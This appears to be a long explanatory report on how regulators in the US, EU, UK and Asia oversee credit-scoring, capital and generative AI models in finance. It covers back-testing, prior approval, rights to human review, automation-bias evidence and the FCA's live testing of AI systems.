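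The weak point is the assumption that defaults are independent. In a recession many borrowers lose their jobs at once, so defaults cluster. Suppose the true default rate is 1.6% in five years out of six and 4% in the sixth, a recession year. The average is exactly 2%, so the model's long-run prediction is correct, but how to interpret the same 30 defaults depends on whether they occurred in a recession.

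| Assumption about the year | Expected defaults | z for 30 defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 2% every year | 20 | 2.26 |
| Calm year, 1.6% | 16 | 3.53 |
| Recession year, 4% | 40 | −1.61 |

Thirty defaults would be a good result in a recession, but in a calm year they would be more alarming than the first calculation suggested. If the bank ignores what kind of year it was, the standard deviation from year to year is about 10 instead of 4.43, so z falls to about 1. The bank should then expect 30 or more defaults in about 16% of years instead of 2%, and nearly all of those years would be recessions.

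To test a long-run average, the bank needs data from more years, and more loans alone are not enough. A lender founded since the last recession has no bad year in its data. If the bank had made 100,000 loans and 3,000 had defaulted, z would be only about 1.1 in a calculation that allows for good and bad years, since this bank should expect 4,000 defaults in a recession. The formula for independent defaults would give a z of 22.6 and make the model look broken.

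A bank can test a model better if it decides beforehand whether a predicted default rate of 2% is a long-run average or a forecast for the coming year. It can also test whether the model still ranks borrowers correctly, since a recession may raise default rates in every score band without changing their order. But a bank can easily blame a poor result on a bad year, so someone who can challenge the model effectively should ask whether the bank would have accepted the same excuse from a vendor.

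### What the 2026 guidance changed

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew an examiner handbook and the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models may also need it. The agencies leave other smaller banks to manage their models through ordinary internal controls, but Regulation B's four conditions still apply to any bank that uses age to score applicants.

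The guidance also says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", so an examiner who finds that a bank has skipped a validation cannot object on that ground alone. But under a footnote, supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies cite their existing rules on the status of guidance for this limit on examiners, so it was not new in April. Stating it so plainly, however, probably makes it harder for an examiner to press a reluctant bank before losses appear.

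The third change is that the agencies excluded generative AI (systems such as language models that produce text or other content) and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a machine-learning model that turns credit records into a probability of default. It does not cover a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends a decision, for which the agencies say only that the bank's existing risk management should guide its controls. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves.

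In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information, a formal call for comments, "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI. In June the request was still planned, but examiners had already begun to ask banks how they used AI in lending, according to *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report published by CNA. The agencies do not appear to have published the request by early December 2026. The FDIC has since separately asked for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology, as FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports. The OCC partly addressed the subject in November with a framework for examiners who look at generative and agentic AI. The framework adds no new requirements for banks, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

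### Permission for capital models

Regulators are much stricter about the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel rules, which bank supervisors agree on internationally, require more capital for riskier loans. A bank can use the rules' standard risk weights or, with its supervisor's permission, estimate the risk with its own models.

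A bank can hold much less capital if its own model gives its loans a lower risk weight than the standard one. Suppose a bank has €100 million of personal loans, the standard weight is 75%, and the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the weighted amount. It needs €6 million. If its own model produces a weight of 50%, it needs €4 million and can use the other €2 million elsewhere. The bank gains from a model that makes its loans look safe, which is a good reason for somebody else to examine the model before the bank uses it.

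The European Central Bank (ECB) judges the credit models of the largest banks in the euro area. In June 2024, these banks used internal models for about 60% of their risk-weighted credit exposure (ECB press release, 2025). The ECB's guide to internal models (2025) explains how it decides whether to let a bank use one. The bank validates the model, documents it well enough for a qualified outsider to replicate it, and applies. The ECB then investigates whether the model meets the legal requirements. After approval, the bank must validate the model again every year. The people who validate it must be separate from those who developed it, and in a large and complex bank the two groups should report to different senior managers.

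The bank must also pass a "use test", which requires it to use the model's ratings in its own lending and risk management. Without this test, it could lend using a careful model and show the supervisor a flattering one. The bank also back-tests the model by comparing predicted default rates with actual ones, much as in the example of the 1,000 loans. Recessions cause the same difficulty here as in that example.

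Permission covers the model as the ECB examined it, so a bank must apply again to make a material change. The ECB generally counts a switch from a mostly traditional model to a mostly machine-learning one as material. It defines machine learning as complex techniques with many parameters and limited explainability, and excludes logistic regression, a standard method for credit scoring. In its 2025 guide, the ECB added a section on these techniques that aims to ensure that people can explain the models adequately and that better performance justifies the extra complexity. The ECB also expects everyone from the developers to the bank's management body to have enough skill to deal with these techniques. It kept this section when it updated the guide in June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*.

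Some machine-learning models adjust themselves as new data arrive, so they can come to differ from the version a supervisor approved. The ECB does not ban these models, which it calls "dynamic", but it expects a bank to monitor the updates and to have clear criteria for when an update counts as a change to the model.

The ECB's approval of banks' capital models is the clearest case of prior approval in finance, but it covers the calculation of capital, not individual loans. A model can be safe for the bank and still wrong for applicants. If a model predicts a 3% default rate for a group whose true rate is 2%, the bank holds more capital than it needs, which doesn't threaten its solvency. The rules even require banks to add a margin of conservatism to their estimates to allow for error. But a bank that refused everyone with a predicted rate above 2.5% would turn away the whole group by mistake.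 The use test connects capital calculations to lending decisions, and the ECB notes that the EU's AI Act could affect capital models through this link.

### Upstart and the no-action letters

American regulators have no equivalent procedure for consumer lending models, but the CFPB once tried something slightly similar. Upstart's software decides whom its partner banks should lend to and at what price. Its machine-learning model considered applicants' education and employment history as well as ordinary credit data. In September 2017 the CFPB issued Upstart the agency's first "no-action letter", which said that CFPB staff had no present intention of recommending action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act over the model described in its application. The letter did not endorse the model's variables or techniques, and because it concerned discrimination, it did not address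 whether the predictions were accurate.

In return, Upstart agreed to a plan for managing the model's risks and to share information on its results. The company compared its model with a hypothetical one that used traditional credit data and no machine learning. About 22 months later, the CFPB published the main findings in *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average annual percentage rate (APR, the yearly cost of a loan including fees) on approved loans was 16% lower. If the traditional model had approved 100 people at an average of 20%, Upstart's would have approved 127 at 16.8%. On a $10,000 loan over three years, the lower rate would save a borrower about $580.

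Approvals rose by 23% to 29% for every racial, ethnic and sex group that Upstart tested. The model approved applicants with credit scores from 620 to 660 about twice as often as the traditional model, and applicants under 25 were 32% more likely to get a loan. Upstart also found no disparities for minority, female or older applicants that called for further analysis under its plan.

These results are encouraging but weak evidence of reliability. They come from Upstart's own simulations, which the CFPB did not replicate, and the comparison model was one Upstart had built for the purpose. They also combine the effects of the new data and the machine learning, so they do not show which of the two helped. Above all, the published findings include no default rates. A model that underestimated risk would also approve more people at lower prices, so judging whether this one is better requires knowing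 how many of the extra borrowers repaid.

The CFPB issued Upstart a second no-action letter in November 2020, which required the company to give notice before it made significant changes to its model. On April 13, 2022, Upstart gave notice that it wanted to add many new variables. The CFPB said it needed time to evaluate them, but Upstart did not want to wait. Its application cited the "rapid pace of change in credit markets" and said it would probably need more urgent revisions, according to Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws* (2022). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) reports that Upstart first asked to shorten the letter's term to 18 months, which would have ended it on May 30, and then asked to end it immediately, which the CFPB treated as a request to terminate. The CFPB ended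 the letter in June 2022.

A month earlier, the agency had also said that its policy on such letters "proved to be ineffective", Banking Dive reports. Its order also cited the risk that the public would misunderstand what the letter meant.

Upstart's partner banks had made 1.3 million loans through it in 2021, worth $11.8 billion. Once the letter ended, Upstart could change its model without waiting for the CFPB, and it lost only its protection from one kind of enforcement. A euro-area bank that no longer wanted to wait for the ECB would have a harder choice. It could keep its old model or seek to return to the standard weights, which in the earlier example would require another €2 million of capital for every €100 million of loans.

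## When does the law require a person to be involved?

Some laws limit what software may decide on its own about a loan applicant, or give the applicant rights after the decision. Almost none of them requires a person to look at an application before the lender decides. In Europe, a person usually gets involved only after the decision, if the applicant asks. American federal law gives a refused applicant the right to know the reasons, but no general right to have a person review the decision.

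### When a score counts as the decision

The best-known limit is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

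There are three exceptions. A lender may decide automatically if doing so is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained how far the article reaches in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose the factors it used or their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

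The Court disagreed and held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA produced this probability automatically, and the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and Article 22 applies to the agency. The Court also read the article as a prohibition, so a firm can breach it even if nobody complains.

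The Court worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a German blog on constitutional law, points out that the outcome depends on a factual finding about how banks used the score. Suppose a large bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who score below 500, while the underwriters at a small cooperative read the files and lend to 40 of every 100 such applicants. The score probably counts as the decision at the bank but as only one input to it at the cooperative, although the agency did the same work for both. An agency therefore can't know its own duties until it knows how its customers use its scores. The ruling also suggests that a bank can't avoid Article 22 by having an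 employee confirm whatever the score implies.

### What the applicant can learn

In 2025 the Court considered what explanation people are entitled to. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Giving the customer the algorithm is not enough, since few people could understand it.

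The Court suggested that a firm could tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might tell a customer that it would have approved her loan if her recorded income had been €200 a month higher. If the lender has recorded her income wrongly, she can see that the mistake mattered. But this explanation does not show that income should carry so much weight in the model. If the model combines hundreds of variables, many other changes may also have reversed the refusal, and the lender chooses which to mention.

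Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse access just by citing trade secrets. A firm that wants to protect them must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the firm's interests against the customer's. The Court also ruled out national laws that, as a rule, deny access when it would reveal a trade secret.

### Britain relaxes the rule

The UK kept the GDPR after it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since February 5, 2026, lets firms automate most of their significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions. Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at TLT, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

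These safeguards require a lender to give an applicant information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The self-employed man who wanted £9,000 for a car can therefore get a person to look at his case, but only after the software has rejected his application.

The Act applies to decisions with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act sets no minimum for how long a reviewer spends or how much information they see. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, and the UK's data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

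Stricter limits remain for special categories of data, such as health, religion and trade union membership. A lender that bases a decision even partly on such data generally needs the applicant's explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest before it can leave the decision to software. These limits may matter more as lenders adopt models that analyse bank statements, which can show union dues or payments to a clinic. A traditional scorecard that uses income and missed payments is much less likely to involve such data.

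The EU may also loosen Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to many of the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments then revised the text, and a May draft, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But the draft also stated that a firm may treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help lenders, because a human underwriter could nearly always have assessed the loan.

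The governments agreed their position on October 21, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Article 22 therefore still applies as the Court interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

### A borrower's right to human review

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), also gives EU borrowers a newer right to demand human intervention when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the borrower without delay and, if it used automated processing, inform them of these rights.

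The word "involves" makes this right broader than the one in Article 22, which covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing. An applicant can use the broader right even if an underwriter made the final decision after reading a score, regardless of whether the underwriter's part was meaningful.

The directive applies from November 20, 2026. It covers credit of up to €100,000 and drops the old minimum of €200, so it now includes some interest-free and instalment purchases, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). Human review of a very small loan may cost more than the lender would have earned from it. If a reviewer costs €30 an hour and spends 20 minutes on a €60 purchase, the review costs €10. Few people will probably contest the refusal of such a small loan, but a lender that gets many requests for review will want its reviewers to be quick.

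Borrowers also depend on their governments to put the directive into national law. Ireland did so with regulations that apply from the same date. A few months before that date, *Nova Diretiva do Crédito ao Consumo*, an opinion piece in the Portuguese newspaper ECO, complained that Portugal had missed the 2025 deadline for its law and had published no draft. It noted that a borrower can't rely on the directive directly against a private lender.

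### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system itself. Its list of "high-risk" systems includes those that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud. The list also includes systems used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not investment advice, so a robo-adviser does not become high-risk just by recommending a portfolio.

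Article 14 requires the provider, usually the firm that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The deployer, the firm that uses the system, must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

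None of this requires a person to take part in every loan decision. A bank could comply with Article 14 while its software grants and refuses loans on its own, if trained staff monitor the results and can intervene. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive would still apply to the individual decisions.

The provider of a credit-scoring system also does its own conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. It reviews its technical documentation and quality management, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. No outside body has to examine the system first. The "high-risk" classification therefore brings a much weaker check here than the ECB's prior approval of capital models.

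These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a separate part of the digital omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for creditworthiness systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendments came into force on July 27 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the law firm NautaDutilh, notes that they left the classification by risk and the rules on conformity assessment unchanged.

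Older systems also get a grace period, whose scope the amendments clarified, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A system already on the market before the requirements apply is generally exempt from them until someone changes its design significantly. A lender could therefore install a new credit model in November 2027 and keep using it under the old rules. Since lenders recalibrate their models regularly, how long a model stays exempt will depend largely on how large a change counts as significant.

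### Reasons instead of a reviewer

American lenders can refuse people automatically without offering them a human review. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give her an adverse action notice that states the specific principal reasons or tells her that she can request them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score.

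The CFPB's official commentary describes ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to identify its reasons for denying credit. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, and reports the factors where the applicant fell furthest short.

| Factor | Her points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
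| Length of credit history | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Missed payments | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 33 | 37 | 4 |
| Income | 48 | 45 | None |

The notice would list her credit history and her missed payments. But if a perfect payment record is worth 45 points, it would have raised her total only to 138, and the lender would still have refused her. If a ten-year credit history is worth 50 points, that alone would have raised her total to 156 and got her the loan. An American lender need not tell her this, because the commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against her. An explanation like the one the EU's Court suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case would include this information.

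With a machine-learning model, there may be no table of points to compare. In circulars in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB took the position that a lender must still give specific and accurate reasons, however complex its model. The agency withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but this could not remove the duty to give reasons, which is in the Act and in Regulation B. The proposal that led to the 2026 changes to Regulation B did not include any change to the notice requirement. The 2026 changes did weaken the other main protection, the ban on discrimination, by removing the effects test.

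If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets an applicant who receives the notice get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. Regulation B requires a lender that considers credit history to consider any information she presents to show that her history is misleading, but it does not specify that a person must do this.

For someone whom software alone has refused a loan, the laws compare as follows.

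| Law | Must a person act before the refusal? | What can the applicant get afterwards? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if no exception applies | Human intervention, a chance to contest, an explanation | May 2018 |
| UK 2025 Act | Only for some uses of sensitive data | Human intervention, a chance to contest, information | February 5, 2026 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | No | An explanation and a review by the lender | November 20, 2026, through national law |
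| EU AI Act | No, but people must be able to oversee the system | An explanation of the system's role in the decision | December 2, 2027 |
| US federal credit law | No | Specific reasons, and correction of errors in the credit report | Already in force |

### Does a reviewer make decisions safer?

The European rules assume that a person can improve on the machine's decision. Whether she does depends on how often the model is wrong, how many of its errors she corrects, and how many good decisions she spoils. If *e* is the model's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects and *f* the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly reverses, review reduces the number of errors only when

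*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects 30% of the errors and wrongly reverses 5% of the good decisions. She fixes 30 decisions and spoils 45, so the total rises from 100 errors to 115. If a better model makes 20 errors, the same reviewer fixes 6 and spoils 49, and the total more than triples to 63. A reviewer who reduced errors with an old scorecard may therefore add errors with a more accurate replacement, even though she works just as carefully.

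Automation bias reduces the share of errors that a reviewer corrects. The clearest numbers come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced.

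Evidence from lending is similar. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, ran an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some got advice from a fair system and others from one that discriminated. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. This casts doubt on whether oversight under Article 14 will catch discrimination, since a reviewer who sees one application at a time may have no way to notice a pattern across thousands.

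A model's output can also change what people are trying to achieve. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) had 2,140 members of the public make simulated decisions about bail or government home improvement loans. The risk assessments improved participants' predictions but also made those deciding on loans more risk-averse, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. The participants were not loan officers, who might have resisted the effect better or been more cautious from the start.

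Other reviewers overrule the machine too readily. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of them did no better than chance. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and also found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI.

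That is fairly strong evidence against having a person approve every routine loan if the model predicts repayment better than she does. It is weaker evidence against human review in general, because in many of these experiments people saw roughly the same information as the machine and had little to add except their own judgment. A borrower who contests a refusal may provide information the model didn't have, such as proof that a debt on her file belongs to someone else.

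Errors are also more common in contested cases. Suppose 50 refused applicants ask for a review and the lender was wrong about 20 of them. Even the mediocre reviewer from the earlier example would correct six of those refusals and wrongly reverse only one or two of the others, and the new documents should help her do better. This is the best argument for the European approach of bringing in a person at the applicant's request. But the approach misses people who don't ask for a review because they don't know their rights or don't suspect a mistake.

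Some people do add useful judgment. The other 10% of the bail judges beat the algorithm when they overrode it, and they seem to have made better use of information it lacked. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) gave a randomly chosen group of business lenders a slider to adjust the output of an AI credit model. Their portfolios performed better over the following year than those of lenders without the slider. Business credit may suit human judgment unusually well, because a lender often knows things about a customer that are not in any database, while a bank that takes thousands of online applications for small personal loans does not.

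A lender's loan records can only partly show whether its reviewers help, because they cover refusals that a reviewer overturned but not approvals that a reviewer turned into refusals. The lender can fill part of this gap by adding test applications with known faults to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch. A reviewer who passes nearly all of them is a weak safeguard, even if she has the authority to reject them.

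## What do regulators ask of newer AI systems before and after launch?

A bank can check a credit model against whether borrowers later repaid, and a robo-adviser can run every possible set of questionnaire answers through its software. Both methods assume that the model stays the same until the firm changes it and that someone can eventually tell whether an output was right. A language model that discusses money with customers fits neither assumption well. The American banking agencies left generative AI out of SR 26-2, but British and Asian regulators have started to describe the evidence they expect from firms that use it.

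### Why a language model is harder to validate

If Hannah's robo-adviser replaces its questionnaire with a chatbot, the firm can test only a sample of the possible conversations. If it tests 3,000 and finds no harmful recommendations, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 produces one. The rule of thumb for this upper limit is three divided by the number of tests. With 200,000 conversations a year, there could still be almost 200 harmful recommendations. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, but a tester who understands pensions will write clearer messages than many customers.

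A language model's wording is normally partly random, so the same question can get sound advice one day and bad advice the next. If a question leads to bad advice in one run out of 50, a single test will miss the fault 98% of the time. The firm would have to ask the question 149 times for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

Freshfields points out that AI models, unlike traditional ones, may update continuously and draw on inputs from third parties. Many firms rent a language model from the company that trains it. If that company changes the model in June, the firm's tests from March won't cover the version its customers are using.

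The hardest problem is probably that advice has no single outcome to compare with a forecast, as a loan does when the borrower repays or defaults. If a chatbot tells a customer to put $32,000 into shares and the market rises, the advice will look good even though the chatbot never asked about her credit card debt. The firm can't wait for results, so it needs experts to grade the answers against written criteria, and they may disagree on borderline answers. A second language model is a much cheaper grader, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

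Mills concludes that "point-in-time" validation, in which a firm tests a model once and approves it, does not always work well for general-purpose models. The problems he lists are opacity, biased data, invented facts, unexpected behaviour and drift, a gradual change in how a model performs. He wants firms to keep testing after launch.

RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that firms at the Bank of England's roundtables in late 2025 complained that traditional validation methods and cautious risk departments were slowing the use of AI, which led to calls for updated expectations on testing. Firms would like faster approval, and a validator who delays a launch may be doing her job. But if she has only the tools for credit scorecards, the delay may not make a chatbot any safer.

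### From the sandbox to live testing

The FCA offers firms two kinds of help through its AI Lab. According to the FCA, the Supercharged Sandbox is for firms that are still experimenting, and AI Live Testing is for those ready to use a system in live markets. A firm with an idea for a debt chatbot could test whether it works in the sandbox, then apply for live testing once the chatbot is ready to try with customers.

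The FCA introduced live testing partly because firms' AI projects were stalling. FIN's *FCA publishes feedback on AI Live Testing* reports that many firms told the FCA their trial versions worked technically but went no further because of regulatory uncertainty and a shortage of skills. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each. The first started in October 2025 and the second in April 2026.

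The second group has eight members, including Barclays, UBS, the credit agency Experian and Scottish Widows (Lloyds Banking Group's pensions business), according to FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026). PwC's *Scaling customer facing AI* lists uses firms were testing in December 2025, including handling complaints, helping people with spending and saving, and supporting financial advice and debt resolution.

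According to a summary of the scheme's terms in Reg Monitoring's *Live Updates*, a firm needs a mature trial version to join and must document the model, its context and risks, governance, human oversight, evaluation and controls. Two chatbots can run on the same model but need very different controls if one only explains pension transfers and the other can carry them out.

The FCA and its technical partner, Advai, then work with the firm on developing, assessing and deploying the system. The FCA's *FS25/5* (2025) says this will include "output-driven validation", which seems to mean judging a system mainly by what it produces. That suits a model whose inner workings nobody can fully explain. For a debt chatbot, testers might invent 200 customers who owe both rent and credit card debt, describe each in several ways, and count how often the chatbot tells them to deal with the rent first.

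A firm gets advice from the FCA's staff and Advai, evidence about its own system and perhaps more confidence to launch. The FCA does not approve the system, and the firm remains responsible for what the system tells customers. If the chatbot later gives someone ruinous advice, the firm can hardly defend itself by saying that the FCA saw the chatbot beforehand. The evidence becomes less useful once the supplier changes the model.

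The second round of tests is due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Other firms may learn a lot about methods from the evaluation, but it will be a poor guide to how well the industry tests its AI, because the participants volunteered and had to show that their systems were mature.

### Good and poor practice

On October 19, 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), its first set of examples of good and poor practice. It draws on supervision, the AI Lab and conversations with industry, and includes 20 short case studies. The examples create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). They show how firms can meet existing ones, above all the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for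 retail customers.

Before launch, the FCA wants a firm to identify what customers need, test outcomes for different kinds of customer and decide who can stop the system. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) describes some firms that assumed their AI's output was clear. Another firm used AI to improve the wording of its replies to complaints, but first tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. The article also describes firms that launched AI tools before setting up governance. When risks emerged, their staff had no clear route for raising a concern or challenging a decision.

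After launch, the firm should monitor outcomes and act quickly on problems. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm that kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to flag customers who might need a human adviser. The FCA also encourages firms to keep an inventory of their AI agents. Without one, a firm could forget about an agent and fail to monitor it or switch it off.

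According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA warns that adding a human reviewer can create a false sense of comfort while faults in the model or its governance remain. A firm that depends on people to prevent bad outcomes should consider changing the model or how it uses it, according to Mondaq (2026). The FCA's warning fits the evidence on automation bias. A firm whose reviewer catches 30% of a chatbot's errors would usually do better to find out why the chatbot makes them.

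Some firms also accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them. One built a product around a single model and had to redesign the product when the supplier retired that model. Another designed its service to allow a change of supplier. The FCA suggests that firms negotiate for notice of model updates and keep a fallback, though a small advice firm probably has little bargaining power with a large AI company.

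The FCA does not expect senior managers to become technical experts, but they must understand the risks well enough to challenge what their staff tell them. ASIC has a similar rule for robo-advisers. Such a rule is harder to satisfy with a language model, which has no written rationale for managers to understand. They may have to settle for knowing which tests the model passed and which actions it can take.

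These are selected examples and do not show how common each fault is. They have no legal force, but they may still matter in practice, since Lewis Silkin expects supervisors to ask firms about the same subjects.

### Strain at the approver and observer levels

Mills found that the existing rules were written mainly for dealings between people. They still work while a person makes the decisions, but he expects them to come under strain as people move to approving or observing decisions instead. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, named executives are responsible for parts of a firm's business and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches there. His main concern is that as AI systems do more of the work, these executives will find it harder to show what steps they took.

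If a system proposes merging the 58-year-old's three workplace pensions and she decides, the firm can keep a record of the proposal, the warnings and her answer. If she only observes, the system might move one of the pensions because of new data from a provider and a model update from a supplier. If she lost a guaranteed income as a result, the firm would have to show that she understood what she had delegated, that the limits on it were sensible and that somebody was monitoring the system. It would also have to work out whether the data, the update or the limits caused the mistake. The firm remains accountable in every case, even for parts of the system that it does not control.

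This strain arises when a firm gives high autonomy to a system that changes without the firm's involvement and whose results are hard to measure. High autonomy alone does not cause it, since automated consumer lending has run at the observer level for years under ordinary supervision.

Mills's third recommendation is that the FCA track how far firms move along the spectrum of autonomy and explain how the Consumer Duty and the managers' regime apply at each stage. The FCA should expect firms to test systems both before launch and in operation, and to have controls that detect when a system goes outside its expected bounds. If supervisors find that interpreting the existing rules is not enough, the FCA should consider changing them. Mills doubts that full autonomy would fit well within the current framework.

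His fourth recommendation is that the FCA build its own capability within the AI Lab to assess AI models and systems used in finance. The FCA would study current models and ones still in development, so that it understood them before firms built core operations on them. At present the FCA may have to rely on what firms and model providers say about their own systems. The new unit would work with developers and researchers, publish what it learned and inform supervision "without becoming a certification function".

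That boundary may be hard to keep. Suppose the unit published a finding that one popular model often misses guaranteed benefits in old pensions. Firms would not need the FCA's permission to use the model, but few compliance departments would approve it for pension advice. Firms could also treat a good result as approval for uses the FCA had never examined. The unit could reduce this risk by stating the version, task and conditions it tested, much as a validator does inside a bank.

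The FCA has accepted both recommendations, at least in outline. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, set out the FCA's response to Mills in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), a speech given on the day of the practice findings. The FCA is building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work. The exception is a proposed public service to help people with their finances. The Paypers reports her view that AI agents need "continuous, conditional assurance". This presumably means that a firm has to keep showing that an agent works, and that the agent's freedom to act depends on the results.

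### Singapore, Hong Kong and the international bodies

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk management on October 7, 2026, which apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The parts on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect in October 2028.

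Under the draft MAS published in November 2025, a bank would need early warning triggers, ways to detect drift and anomalies, and the ability to deactivate a system after launch, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*. When a model changed, the bank would decide whether the change was significant and, if so, validate the model again. MAS had planned a 12-month transition, but the final timetable gives banks 24 months for the life-cycle controls. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models while working on his review, and a bank in Singapore may replace its model several times before those controls apply.

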